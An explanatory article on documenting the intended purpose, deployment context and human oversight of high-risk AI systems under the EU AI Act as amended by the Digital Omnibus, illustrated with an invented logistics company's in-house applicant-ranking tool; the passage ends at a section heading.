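# Business owners and the documentation of intended purpose, deployment context and human oversight under the EU AI Act

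## The law, the roles and the documents

The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules start to apply in stages. The Act classifies AI by the risk of each use, and the European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels. The highest level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. The second covers high-risk uses, the third covers uses that mainly require disclosure, and the fourth covers the many remaining uses, which the Act mostly leaves unregulated. Most of the paperwork applies to high-risk uses, which the Commission says include exam scoring, credit scoring and CV-sorting software for recruitment.

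A high-risk system has to meet requirements on data, testing, logging, accuracy and human oversight, and nearly all of these depend on what the system is for. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the current wording of these requirements. Training data must be representative for the intended purpose, test thresholds must suit it, and oversight must match the risks, the system's autonomy and its context of use. The same ranking model could therefore meet the requirements for one kind of job but not for another.

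Judging such a system therefore requires three descriptions of it. The intended purpose is the use the provider intends, including its specific context and conditions, as stated in instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The deployment context is the actual setting: the process, the people affected, the users, the place, the volume and the connected systems. The account of human oversight covers who can understand, monitor, override or stop the system, and how.

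Engineers can rarely write these descriptions alone, because they may not know how many applications arrive in a week, what a recruiter does with a low score, or who may overrule the score. The people who run the hiring process know these details. The manager responsible for that process is the business owner, a term from corporate governance that does not appear in the Act.

### Provider and deployer

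The Act divides most duties between providers and deployers. A provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal purposes. For example, a software company that sells a CV sorter is a provider, and an employer that buys and uses it is a deployer.

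The provider does most of its work before launch. It must manage risks, write the technical documentation and instructions for use, and build in logging and the means of human oversight. It must also run a quality management system and put the AI system through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the requirements. The deployer, whose work comes mostly after launch, must follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system and keep its logs. An employer must also inform workers' representatives and affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. If a system covered by the Act's list of sensitive uses helps make decisions about people, the deployer must inform those people.

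An AI system can be high-risk in two ways. In the first, the system is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, and the product needs a third-party assessment. In the second, the system's use appears in Annex III, which covers employment, education, credit and several other areas. Annex III has exceptions, which depend largely on the purpose the provider has stated.

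An organisation can be both provider and deployer. The Act's definition of "putting into service" covers supply to a deployer or "for own use", and the definition of provider applies whether or not anyone pays. A company that builds a system for its own staff is therefore a provider even if it has no customers for the system, and it has the duties of both roles.

The Act's documents are an awkward fit for a company that builds AI systems for its own use. They are designed for a handover in which one organisation writes instructions and another reads them and complains if they are vague. Within such a company, the handover is between two departments, with no contract or buyer, so nobody has a commercial reason to insist on a clear text.

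### An invented example: ranking applicants at a logistics company

A hypothetical logistics company with 2,000 employees moves freight for retailers and provides no public service. It receives more applications for warehouse and driver jobs than its recruiters can read closely, so its own software team builds a tool that ranks the applicants for each vacancy. Recruiters see the ranked list and decide whom to interview. The company plans to put the tool into service in January 2028. The head of recruitment runs the hiring process and is the tool's business owner.

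The company is the provider because it developed the tool and puts it into service under its own name. It is also the deployer because its recruiters use the tool under its authority. If it had bought a finished product and used it as sold, it would be only the deployer.

The Act does not cover research, testing and development before a system goes into service, so the software team can try out early versions on past applications without meeting the high-risk requirements. Data protection law still applies to those applications. Tests in real-world conditions, such as tests on current applicants, are not exempt. The exemption also does little to reduce the paperwork, because the technical documentation must exist before the tool goes live. The head of recruitment has to supply the facts for it during development, when the process the tool will serve may still be changing.

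### The dates, and what the Digital Omnibus changed

The rules for Annex III systems did not apply from 2 August 2026 as planned, because the EU first amended the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package on digital law, and the legislators then split off the AI part and passed it quickly to meet the August deadline. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026 and the Council its decision on 29 June. The law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

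According to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the technical standards that providers were supposed to follow were late, as were the national authorities and the arrangements for conformity assessment. Together, these delays had made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected".

The Commission had at first wanted a movable start. In a presentation to member states, which the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025) reproduces, it proposed that the high-risk rules should begin once it had confirmed that standards and guidelines were available, with two end dates as a backstop. The final law has no such trigger. It keeps the two end dates as fixed dates, which the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now lists:

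- 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems under Annex III, including recruitment tools;
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I.

These duties are therefore law, but they do not apply yet. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* specifies that the delay covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the classification rules, the requirements for systems and the obligations of providers and deployers. According to the Commission's presentation, no AI system counts as high-risk in law until the classification rules apply. Until then, rights elsewhere in the Act that depend on that status, such as the right to an explanation under Article 86, have no practical effect.

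Other parts of the Act already apply to the logistics company. For example, it may not use emotion recognition on its staff, and it must take measures to support AI literacy among the people who work with its systems.

Fixed dates help with planning, but the standards may still be unfinished in December 2027, a risk that the movable start would have reduced. The Commission said in the presentation that harmonised standards are voluntary, so providers can comply without them, and that it would publish guidelines to bridge the gap. This is legally correct, but a company launching in January 2028 may have to work out for itself what an adequate description of purpose or oversight looks like. White & Case also argue that the extra time "does not materially reduce the work required".

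#### Systems already in use

Under the amended Article 111, which Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces, the Act applies to the operators of a system already in service before the high-risk rules start to apply only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The Act's bans apply regardless. For systems intended for use by public authorities, the exemption lasts only until a separate deadline in August 2030, according to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum (FPF).

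As a private employer, the logistics company could stay outside the high-risk rules if it launched its tool in November 2027 instead of January 2028, as long as it did not significantly change its design. How long that would last is uncertain, because companies retrain and extend software of this kind. Recital 177 of the Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", one form of which is a change to the intended purpose. A company that relies on the exemption would need to show what the tool was for on the day the rules began and that this has not changed since, so it too has good reason to keep a dated statement of purpose.

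### Which documents carry the descriptions

Information about an AI system's intended purpose, deployment context and human oversight is spread over several documents, which have different authors, readers and lifetimes. Two kinds of outside reader recur in the table: national authorities, which supervise the market and can demand documents, and notified bodies, which are independent organisations that assess certain systems before launch.

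| Document | What it carries | Who writes it | Who reads it | How long it is kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | The intended purpose, an assessment of the oversight measures, and the evidence that the system meets the requirements | The provider, before launch | National authorities; a notified body where one is involved | 10 years from launch |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Purpose, accuracy, known risks, and the oversight measures the deployer needs | The provider | The deployer, including its overseers | 10 years from launch, as part of the technical documentation |
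| Quality management records (Article 17) | Procedures for design, testing, changes and incidents, and the responsibilities of managers and staff | The provider | National authorities; a notified body where one is involved | 10 years from launch |
| Logs (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | A record of events while the system runs | The system, automatically; provider and deployer each keep the logs they control | The deployer and the provider, for monitoring; authorities on request | At least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
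| Data protection impact assessment (Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR) | The planned use of personal data and its risks to people | The deployer, where the GDPR requires one | The deployer's data protection staff; in some cases the data protection authority | The AI Act sets no period |
| Fundamental rights impact assessment (Article 27) | The process, the period and frequency of use, the groups affected, and oversight as carried out | Certain deployers, before first use | The market surveillance authority, which receives the results | The Act sets no period; the deployer updates it when the facts change |

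The logistics company, as provider and deployer, is responsible for the first four rows. It will probably also have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, since it scores people on their personal data. Article 26 requires the deployer to use the information in the instructions for use when it carries out that assessment. If the instructions describe the tool as an aid for sorting applications, but recruiters never open the bottom half of the list, the assessment starts from an inaccurate account of how the tool is used.

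The duty in the last row does not apply to the company, because it falls on public bodies, private entities that provide public services, and deployers of certain credit-scoring and insurance systems. The template for the assessment is still a draft, and the European Commission is accepting comments on it until 15 January 2027 (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026). The questions in Article 27 are still a useful model for other deployers, because they cover the deployment context more directly than the rest of the Act does.

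Under Article 43, the provider of a recruitment tool carries out the conformity assessment itself, without a notified body, so no outsider reads the technical documentation before launch. The documentation has to make sense on its own, because the first outsider to read it may be an inspector who arrives years later, after a complaint, when the head of recruitment and the original engineers may have moved on.

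The retention periods also differ. The ten years run from launch, so the logistics company must keep its technical documentation until January 2038, while it may in principle delete logs after six months. An applicant who challenges a rejection after a year could then find a complete statement of how recruiters were supposed to use the ranking but no log of what the tool did with that application. Six months is only the minimum, and the Act requires a period "appropriate to the intended purpose". Data protection law, however, restricts keeping personal data longer than necessary. The software team cannot choose the period by itself, because the choice depends on how long hiring rounds last and when disputes tend to arise.

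### The simplified form for smaller companies

Smaller providers may supply the contents of Annex IV in simplified form. The original Act gave this option to small and medium-sized enterprises, and the Digital Omnibus extended it to "small mid-caps". ACT, a trade association that had pressed for the extension, gives the limits for a small mid-cap as under 750 employees and €150 million in turnover in *What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026). The invented logistics company has 2,000 employees, so it has to write the full file.

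A company that chooses the simplified route must use a simplified form that the Commission "shall establish", according to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, which shows the consolidated text of 27 July 2026. In early December 2026 there was still no sign of a published form. In its December 2025 presentation, the Commission undertook to prepare the guidance required by Article 11 before the article applies. For Annex III systems, that now means by 2 December 2027.

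Until then, a company of 300 people building its own ranking tool can only work from the full list in Annex IV. It would lose little by starting there, because the form will shorten the documentation without changing the requirements the tool has to meet. Someone in the business will still have to describe what the tool is for.

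## Who inside an organisation answers for purpose and oversight

The AI Act places its duties on organisations. It calls those with duties "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors, product manufacturers and authorised representatives. A head of recruitment who acts for an employer is none of these. If the logistics company's ranking tool breaches the Act, the authority deals with the company. Whether the head of recruitment is then held responsible depends on the company's own rules and on employment law.

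Article 17, on the provider's quality management system, is the closest the Act comes to defining internal roles. Point (m) of its list, in Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, requires "an accountability framework setting out the responsibilities of the management and other staff" for all the other items, which include design, testing, data management, risk management, monitoring after launch, incident reporting and record-keeping. Neither intended purpose nor human oversight has its own entry. A company could therefore name someone for every entry and still have nobody who answers for the statement of purpose, on which most of the other work depends.

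Article 17 lets a smaller provider run a simpler quality management system, as long as its AI systems still comply. The article does not apply to deployers. A deployer must assign human oversight but can otherwise organise its staff as it likes.

### What EN 18286 adds

EN 18286:2026, a technical standard on quality management systems for the purposes of the AI Act, now fills in some of the detail. A provider who applies a harmonised standard benefits from a presumption of conformity with the requirements it covers, but only if the Commission has published the standard's reference in the Official Journal.

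EN 18286 has reached that stage. According to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026. It became applicable as a harmonised standard on 14 October, after Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 was published. The Ingenieros.es article *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada para la gestión* (2026) dates the Commission's announcement to 19 October. The logistics company can therefore rely on the standard for its launch in January 2028, even if other standards are still missing then.

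The presumption of conformity is narrow because EN 18286 covers how a provider organises its work, not the quality of a particular system. The consultation draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), lists the requirements for the AI system separately, including those on data, accuracy and human oversight. The provider has to show that it meets each one through other standards or its own evidence.

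The draft's clause on management responsibility, whose wording may differ in the final text, requires top management to provide the resources and assign responsibility for the quality management system. The provider must define who has decision-making authority for each AI system, and which roles it consults or informs at each stage of the system's life. One role must be accountable for risk management and for approving risk controls. The provider may outsource any of these roles, but it remains responsible for the result.

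The draft has a single sentence on the intended purpose in its clause on the start of a project, which states that the provider "shall determine" it. The draft does not assign this to any role, but it requires the provider to have, or have access to, people competent to understand the purpose, and it allows that competence to come from outside.

*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, describes EN 18286 as a possible "practical basis for defining responsibilities". That fits the draft better than the claim in CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* that the standard "changes everything". A company that follows the draft has to write down who decides what, but it has to work out for itself whom to list, such as the head of recruitment.

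### The argument for the business side

The case for giving this task to the business side has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The Act measures a system's risks, data and performance against its intended purpose.
2. The intended purpose includes which decision the output feeds, and whom that decision affects.
3. The unit that runs the process decides those facts.
4. Engineers therefore cannot supply the intended purpose alone.

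Article 3 of the Act supports the claim about measurement by defining performance as "the ability of an AI system to achieve its intended purpose". Suppose the software team finds that the ranking matches recruiters' past choices in 85% of cases. That is a good result if the tool is meant to predict whom recruiters would pick, but very weak evidence of performance if it is meant to find the drivers who will pass a road test. Somebody has to decide which of the two the company wants.

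Including the decision and the people affected in the purpose is an interpretation of the Act, whose definition refers only to "the specific context and conditions of use". However, the high-risk uses listed in Annex III are mostly decisions and processes, such as filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. A statement of purpose that left out the decision could not show whether the system belonged on that list.

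The unit running the process does not always decide these facts. At the logistics company, the head of recruitment decides how far down the list recruiters read and whether a low score leads to a rejection, but in another company a central operations department might set those rules, or an agreement with the works council might limit them. The person to ask is whoever can change the process, whatever their job title.

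The facts in the text come from recruitment, so someone there has to confirm them and report when they change. This would still be true if the engineers spent a week with the recruiters and drafted the text themselves, though they might well write it better.

### Objections

Business owners may misjudge what a model can do. The head of recruitment might write that the tool ranks applicants for "all operational jobs", when nearly all the past applications in the training data came from warehouse staff and van drivers. The tool could not meet that purpose, because the data includes hardly any lorry drivers. This is a good reason to have the developers check the stated purpose against their test results and to let them refuse one that the results do not support. They could do this during the review required by the draft of EN 18286, in which the provider must check before launch whether the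 system's requirements "can be met". If the developers refuse, the business owner still has to choose between narrowing the purpose and waiting for more data.

The objection about incentives is harder to answer. The head of recruitment wants the tool by January and can expect less paperwork if the description sounds harmless. "Helps recruiters sort applications" sounds much safer than "determines which applications anyone reads", though both could describe the same tool.

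High-risk systems must have human oversight, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq of the Commission's draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. Having that oversight does not take a system out of the high-risk category. The provider must also assess the intended use before launch, so it cannot wait to see how people use the system.

The main protection is to have someone outside recruitment approve the statement. After launch, that person can compare it with the logs. If recruiters open only 30 of 200 applications, the tool is doing more than sorting. Before launch, there are no logs from live use, so compliance staff mostly have to rely on what recruitment tells them. A trial on past applications would help a little. Having the developers draft the statement would not remove the problem, because they also want to launch the tool.

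Business owners also do not fully control the intended purpose, because it depends partly on the provider's promotional and sales material, which marketing staff usually write. If a salesperson at a software company promises that a CV sorter "also works for promotions", the purpose may include a use that nobody has tested. The logistics company does not sell its tool, but it might publish a post on its careers page about how AI finds its best drivers. It is unclear whether an announcement made only to staff would count as promotional material, but an inspector could at least treat it as evidence of what the company intended.

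This objection shows that the business owner needs a say in announcements. Marketing staff need an agreed text to check their wording against, and someone has to maintain it.

### A division of work for the ranking tool

The table shows one workable arrangement for the logistics company. The Act and the draft standard leave the details to the provider. "Compliance" means the company's legal or compliance staff, and the overseers are the recruiters the company assigns to human oversight.

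| Item | Who drafts it | Who checks it | Who approves it | Who updates it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement of intended purpose | Head of recruitment | Developers, against test results; overseers, against daily practice | Compliance | Head of recruitment, before the tool serves a new type of job, user or decision |
| Classification as high-risk or not | Compliance | Head of recruitment and developers, for the facts | Top management | Compliance, whenever the purpose changes |
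| Description of the deployment context | Head of recruitment | Overseers | Compliance | Head of recruitment, when volumes, sites or connected software change |
| Foreseeable misuse and the measures against it | Developers, with examples from overseers | Head of recruitment | The person in compliance who answers for risk management | Developers, after each report of a new misuse |
| Accuracy targets and test plan | Developers | Head of recruitment, for the cost of each kind of error | Compliance | Developers, before each retraining |
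| Oversight features in the software | Developers | Overseers, by trying them out | Head of recruitment | Developers, with each new version |
| Oversight arrangements among staff | Head of recruitment | Overseers | Compliance | Head of recruitment, when staffing or workload changes |
| Instructions for use | Developers | Overseers | Head of recruitment | Developers, with each new version |
| Announcements about the tool | Communications staff | Head of recruitment | Compliance | Communications staff, when the purpose changes |

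Each item in the table has only one approver, who is never the person who drafted it. There is only one because, if three departments sign a document, each can assume that another has read it properly. Compliance staff therefore have a lot to approve, including matters they know little about. They have to make sure that the developers and recruiters have done their checks and that the different documents describe the same tool, but they do not need to judge whether 85% is a good result.

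The head of recruitment has to check the accuracy targets because different errors have different consequences. If the tool ranks a poor applicant too high, the company wastes an interview. If it ranks a good applicant too low, that person may never hear why, and the company will probably never notice. The developers can shift the balance between these errors, but they should not have to decide alone which error matters more.

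Overseers check several of the documents because they see the tool every day. They also report to the head of recruitment, so pointing out errors in the official description is awkward. The draft of EN 18286 describes an optional channel for raising concerns, with confidentiality and protection from reprisals. Such a channel would be worth having here, even in a team of ten. The draft also calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives when developing a system to recruit or manage workers, so that the provider knows which effects to investigate.

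The tasks in the last column are the most likely to be missed. A launch has a date and a project manager, but later changes tend to come one at a time. For example, a recruiter might start using the scores for office jobs during a busy month, it works well enough, and nobody thinks of it as a change of purpose. The CEN-CENELEC draft requires that the function that first approved a document, or another designated function with the relevant background information, also approve changes to it. The company should therefore assign the tasks to posts rather than named people, and include the file in the handover when the head of recruitment leaves.

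### Similar roles in other frameworks

ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 international standard for AI management systems, is voluntary and open to organisations that develop, provide or use AI. It requires top management to assign responsibilities, and one of its controls requires the organisation to define AI roles according to its own needs. The accompanying guidance suggests areas that may need a responsible person, including risk management, impact assessment and human oversight, but does not prescribe a business owner.

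The draft of EN 18286 adapts several clauses from ISO/IEC 42001, including those on top management and quality policy, but ties them to legal compliance. A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate will probably have a list of roles it can reuse, but the certificate does not give it a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

Banks have had a closer equivalent of the business owner for longer. In 2011 the US Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, known as SR 11-7. It generally made business units responsible for the risk of the models they used and made each model's owner accountable for the model's use and performance. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with enough independence to give it and enough influence to get changes made. In its 2023 principles, the UK's Prudential Regulation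 Authority added that a bank should give a named senior manager overall responsibility for managing model risk.

The banking model supports the division of work above, but it depends on an incentive that recruitment lacks. A bank can lose money when a credit model is wrong, so the unit that owns the model has a reason to want an honest description of it. In recruitment, most of the harm from a ranking tool's errors falls on applicants who never reach an interview, so a company that copies the banking roles needs stronger independent checks than a bank would.

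The AI Act partly exempts financial institutions from its requirement to have a quality management system. Under Article 17, an institution that complies with the governance rules in EU financial services law counts as having one. It must still follow the Act's rules on risk management, monitoring after launch and incident reporting.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses the four responsibilities that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires providers to allocate: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The code does not cover recruitment tools as such, but its four responsibilities can be compared with the roles in the logistics company. Top management would have oversight, the head of recruitment would own much of the risk, and compliance staff would provide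 support and monitoring. Nobody in the table provides assurance, an independent check on whether the whole arrangement works. Internal audit could do this, perhaps once a year.

### When the company buys the system

If the logistics company bought a finished ranking tool, the software vendor would be the provider and would state the intended purpose. The head of recruitment would still be the business owner, but on the deployer's side, and would mostly read documentation rather than write it. The main task would be to compare the vendor's description with the company's own hiring process, preferably before the company signs a contract.

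The vendor writes for many customers and cannot know how each of them hires. Its instructions might describe a tool for shortlisting office staff from full CVs, while the logistics company receives short forms that drivers fill in on their phones. Only someone who knows the company's hiring process is likely to notice the difference. The difference also matters legally, because Article 26 requires the deployer to use the system according to the instructions and, where it controls the input data, to make sure the data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose.

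| Task | The company builds the tool | The company buys the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The head of recruitment drafts it | The head of recruitment compares the vendor's text with the hiring process |
| Technical limits | The developers explain them and can run more tests | The vendor explains them in the instructions; further answers may depend on the contract |
| Oversight | The head of recruitment can ask for new features | The head of recruitment organises staff around the features that exist |
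| Problems in use | The head of recruitment tells the developers | The company informs the vendor and, if the system may present a risk as the Act defines it, the authority |
| A new use for the tool | The company revises its own documents and assessments | The company asks the vendor first, because a new purpose can make the company a provider |

The Act does not require a deployer to set up an accountability framework, so a company does not have to appoint a business owner for a system it buys. Leaving responsibility for purpose and oversight to the purchasing department would still be unwise, because buyers can compare prices and security certificates but do not know how a recruiter uses a score.

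Many companies will build a tool on top of someone else's model or component. The company is still the provider of the finished tool. Under Article 25, it needs a written agreement with the supplier on the information, technical access and other help it needs to comply. Suppliers that make components publicly available under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The software team can negotiate most of the agreement, but it needs the statement of purpose first, because a supplier's test results for customer service chats, for example, are of little use for a tool that ranks drivers.

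### Fines

The Act has no separate fine for a poor statement of purpose. The statement leads to a fine indirectly, when it causes the company to breach one of its duties as provider or deployer. Agent Liability EU, a compliance website, describes the three levels in Article 99:

- up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for the banned practices;
- up to €15 million or 3% for most other duties, including those of deployers;
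- up to €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information.

The higher figure in each pair is normally the limit. If the logistics company had a turnover of €600 million, it could be fined up to €18 million for failing to meet the requirements for high-risk systems. For small and medium-sized enterprises the lower figure applies, and the Digital Omnibus extended their special consideration in penalties to small mid-caps. The logistics company is too large to benefit. Authorities cannot impose fines for breaching the high-risk duties until those duties apply in December 2027.

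These figures are maximums, as Agent Liability EU also stresses, and a first offence over a badly worded document is unlikely to bring a fine anywhere near them. When setting the amount, authorities must consider how serious the breach was, whether it was intentional or negligent, and what technical and organisational measures the company had taken. A written division of work can help the company if people followed it. If the file shows that a developer warned about lorry drivers and nobody replied, it will probably count against the company.

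If an authority asks for the technical documentation and the company sends a description that stopped being true a year earlier, the company may have supplied incorrect information on top of the original breach. The head of recruitment is probably the only person who could have spotted the error before the file went out.

The fine under Article 99 falls on the company as operator. A head of recruitment who signed a false description might lose their job, but would not normally be fined personally.

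### Documents as evidence in court

People who suffer harm can also go to court, where the same documents may serve as evidence. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states must transpose it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. It also covers companies that develop products in-house for their own use.

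The Directive makes a manufacturer liable without fault if a defective product causes certain kinds of damage. A court deciding whether a product is defective considers how the manufacturer presented it, including any instructions, and how people could reasonably be expected to use it. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The court also presumes a defect if the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.

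The Directive will rarely matter for the ranking tool, however. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, with exceptions for professional property and data. Discrimination or purely financial loss alone is not enough for a claim, so an applicant who missed out on a job would usually need another legal basis. The Directive would matter much more if the company built an AI system to steer vehicles around its yard and one hit a visiting driver. A statement that the system was only for use in an empty yard would then be important evidence, as would any record that managers knew people walked through the yard every day.

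A rejected applicant would more likely rely on equal-treatment law. Under the EU's equal-treatment directives, once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Meister* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, or on what criteria. It added that a national court may consider an employer's refusal to give any information when deciding whether there are enough facts to presume discrimination. Facing such a claim, the logistics company would want to show what the tool was for, what recruiters did with the scores and who had checked for unfair effects. A dated statement with a record of its approval would help, but it would also let the applicant's lawyer compare it with what the recruiters actually did.

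## Writing the statement of intended purpose

Annex IV requires the technical documentation to include a statement of intended purpose, and Article 3(12) defines what it covers, but the Act does not prescribe its form. The head of recruitment could in theory write a single sentence, though a page is more realistic because the software team cannot choose tests or data until they have answers from the statement to specific questions about the hiring process.

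### The definition in Article 3(12)

The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definition, under which only the provider's intention counts, as stated in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a recruiter starts using the ranking to choose staff for promotion, the intended purpose stays the same and the recruiter is acting outside it. The definition is harder to apply at the logistics company, which is both provider and deployer. If the head of recruitment approves the new use, the definition does not settle whether the company is misusing its own tool or has changed its intention as provider. The company can reduce the confusion with an internal rule that a new use stays outside the intended purpose until someone amends the approved text.

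A statement that names only a function is incomplete, because the Act's definition of intended purpose also includes the context and conditions of use. "Ranks applicants" describes what the software does, but not where or for whom. The context here would be the company's hiring of warehouse staff and drivers. The conditions are whatever must be true for a use to count as intended, for example that the recruiter has had training and the applicant has filled in the standard form. The Act does not further define "context" or "conditions".

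Under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), the description should cover the system's functions and leave "no ambiguity regarding its scope and its intended use". A provider that intends several uses should describe each one. Any limits must be consistent across all materials. The draft also covers contracts, terms of service and usage policies, which Article 3(12) does not mention. Sales material can affect whether a system counts as high-risk. For the logistics company, "all materials" could include training slides and the help text inside the tool. The easiest way to keep them consistent is to write the statement once and copy it word for word.

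### Where the definition comes from

The concept of intended purpose comes from EU law on medical devices, where the same object can be a laboratory instrument or a diagnostic device depending on its use. The 1993 directive on medical devices defined it through the manufacturer's labelling, instructions and promotional material. The Medical Devices Regulation, which replaced the directive, added sales materials, statements and the clinical evaluation. The AI Act's definition drops the label and the clinical evaluation, and adds the technical documentation and the context and conditions of use. The technical documentation matters most for a tool like the logistics company's, which has no label or sales brochure.

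In *Brain Products* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice explained how much the manufacturer's purpose matters in deciding whether a product is a medical device. According to the law firm Covington's *CJEU clarifies medical device borderline* (2012), the Dutch company BioSemi sold a system called ActiveTwo, which recorded electrical signals from the brain, heart and muscles. Researchers used it in cognitive science, and BioSemi's website stated that it was not for diagnosing or treating disease. A competitor, Brain Products, argued that ActiveTwo needed certification as a medical device because doctors could use it for diagnosis. The Court disagreed because BioSemi had not conceived the product for medical purposes.

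That ruling gives the writer of a purpose statement a lot of freedom. The Advocate General, who advises the Court, had suggested a limit under which a product that by its nature clearly serves only a medical purpose is a medical device, whatever its manufacturer writes. Covington notes that the Court did not take up this point.

Five years later, the Court applied the same reasoning to software. The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (Fourth Chamber) of 7 December 2017* (2017), known as *Snitem*, concerned programs that compare a patient's data with the drugs a doctor is considering and warn of interactions or excessive doses. The Court held that software used in a medical setting falls under the directive only if the purpose defined by its manufacturer is specifically medical. These programs had such a purpose, but software that only archives, collects or transmits data does not.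 If a product combines both kinds of module, only the medical modules fall under the directive. Under the Commission guidelines cited by the Court, the manufacturer identifies the boundaries between the modules.

The Court returned to the subject on 2 July 2026 in *Diagramm Halbach*, a case about blank wristbands for identifying hospital patients. The manufacturer's promotional material had cited statistics on medication errors. According to Osborne Clarke's *CJEU judgment redraws the perimeter of EU medical device rules* (2026), the Court held that only information about the use of the product itself is decisive, not general statements about patient safety. The wristbands also had to be objectively capable of a medical function, which they were not. Another law firm's analysis, Sidley's *Is my product a medical device?*, advises companies to review software feature by feature and to keep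 their statements and claims in line with what it does.

These rulings concern the definition of a medical device, and the Court may read the AI Act differently, but they offer some guidance for the ranking tool. If the tool also schedules interviews, the statement should describe that function separately. A phrase such as "fairer hiring for everyone" adds little to the statement because it describes a hoped-for benefit. A provider can choose among its software's possible uses, but a description that does not match the software's functions is unlikely to protect the provider.

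### What depends on the statement

#### Risks and foreseeable misuse

Under Article 9, the provider has to run a risk management process throughout the system's life. As Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act sets out, the provider must:

1. identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended;
2. estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
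3. evaluate other risks that come to light through monitoring after launch;
4. adopt measures against the risks, so that those that remain are acceptable.

The article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through the system's design or through technical information.

Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use outside the intended purpose that can be expected from ordinary human behaviour or interaction with other systems. At the logistics company, a recruiter might reuse last month's scores for a new vacancy. The company's applicant database might also import the scores and send rejection letters to everyone who scored below 40, even though nobody decided that it should.

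Narrowing the intended purpose saves less work than a company might hope, because likely uses outside it count as misuse that the company must consider. If the statement for a recruitment tool excludes lorry drivers, for example, the company still has to consider what happens when a busy recruiter uses the tool to rank them anyway.

Article 9 requires the provider to adopt measures against the risks of intended use, but a later paragraph requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks "identified and evaluated" in the whole process, which includes misuse. It is safer to read the article as requiring measures for both intended use and misuse.

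The provider must also consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Some applicants for warehouse jobs may be 16 or 17, and the software team may not think of them if the statement mentions only "applicants".

#### Tests and thresholds

Article 9(8) requires tests against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that the provider has defined beforehand and that suit the intended purpose. For the ranking tool, a threshold might be that in at least nine out of ten test vacancies, at least 80% of the first 30 applicants on the list are suitable. Defining the threshold before testing matters because developers who see the results first can choose one that the tool happens to meet.

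Since the Act measures performance against the intended purpose, the statement has to describe something a test can measure. If the stated purpose is only to find "the best candidates" and the head of recruitment does not say what "best" means, the developers will decide, probably by using whatever label the old data contain.

#### Data

Article 10 requires the provider to use data that are representative for the intended purpose and its setting, and to state its assumptions about what the data measure and represent. If the company trains the tool on past decisions to invite applicants to interview, the data measure which applicants recruiters liked, and the provider must state its assumption that recruiters liked people who could do the job.

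Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, turn this duty into questions that a recruitment team could answer. They worked with the development and compliance teams of an Italian bank, Intesa Sanpaolo, on a toolkit that breaks Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into 94 checklist items and 488 questions. One question is which candidate features the provider assumes will predict job performance. The suggested evidence includes domain experts' views and ablation tests, in which developers remove one item from a CV and see how the score changes. For example, the head of recruitment can judge whether a forklift certificate predicts good work, and an ablation test can show how much the tool relies on the certificate.

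Their example is a system that uses another company's language model without further training. When developing a system involves no model training, Article 10's data rules apply only to the testing data. The logistics company would then have less data to document, but it would rely more on its tests, so it would need to state the system's purpose precisely enough to test.

### How one phrase changes the work

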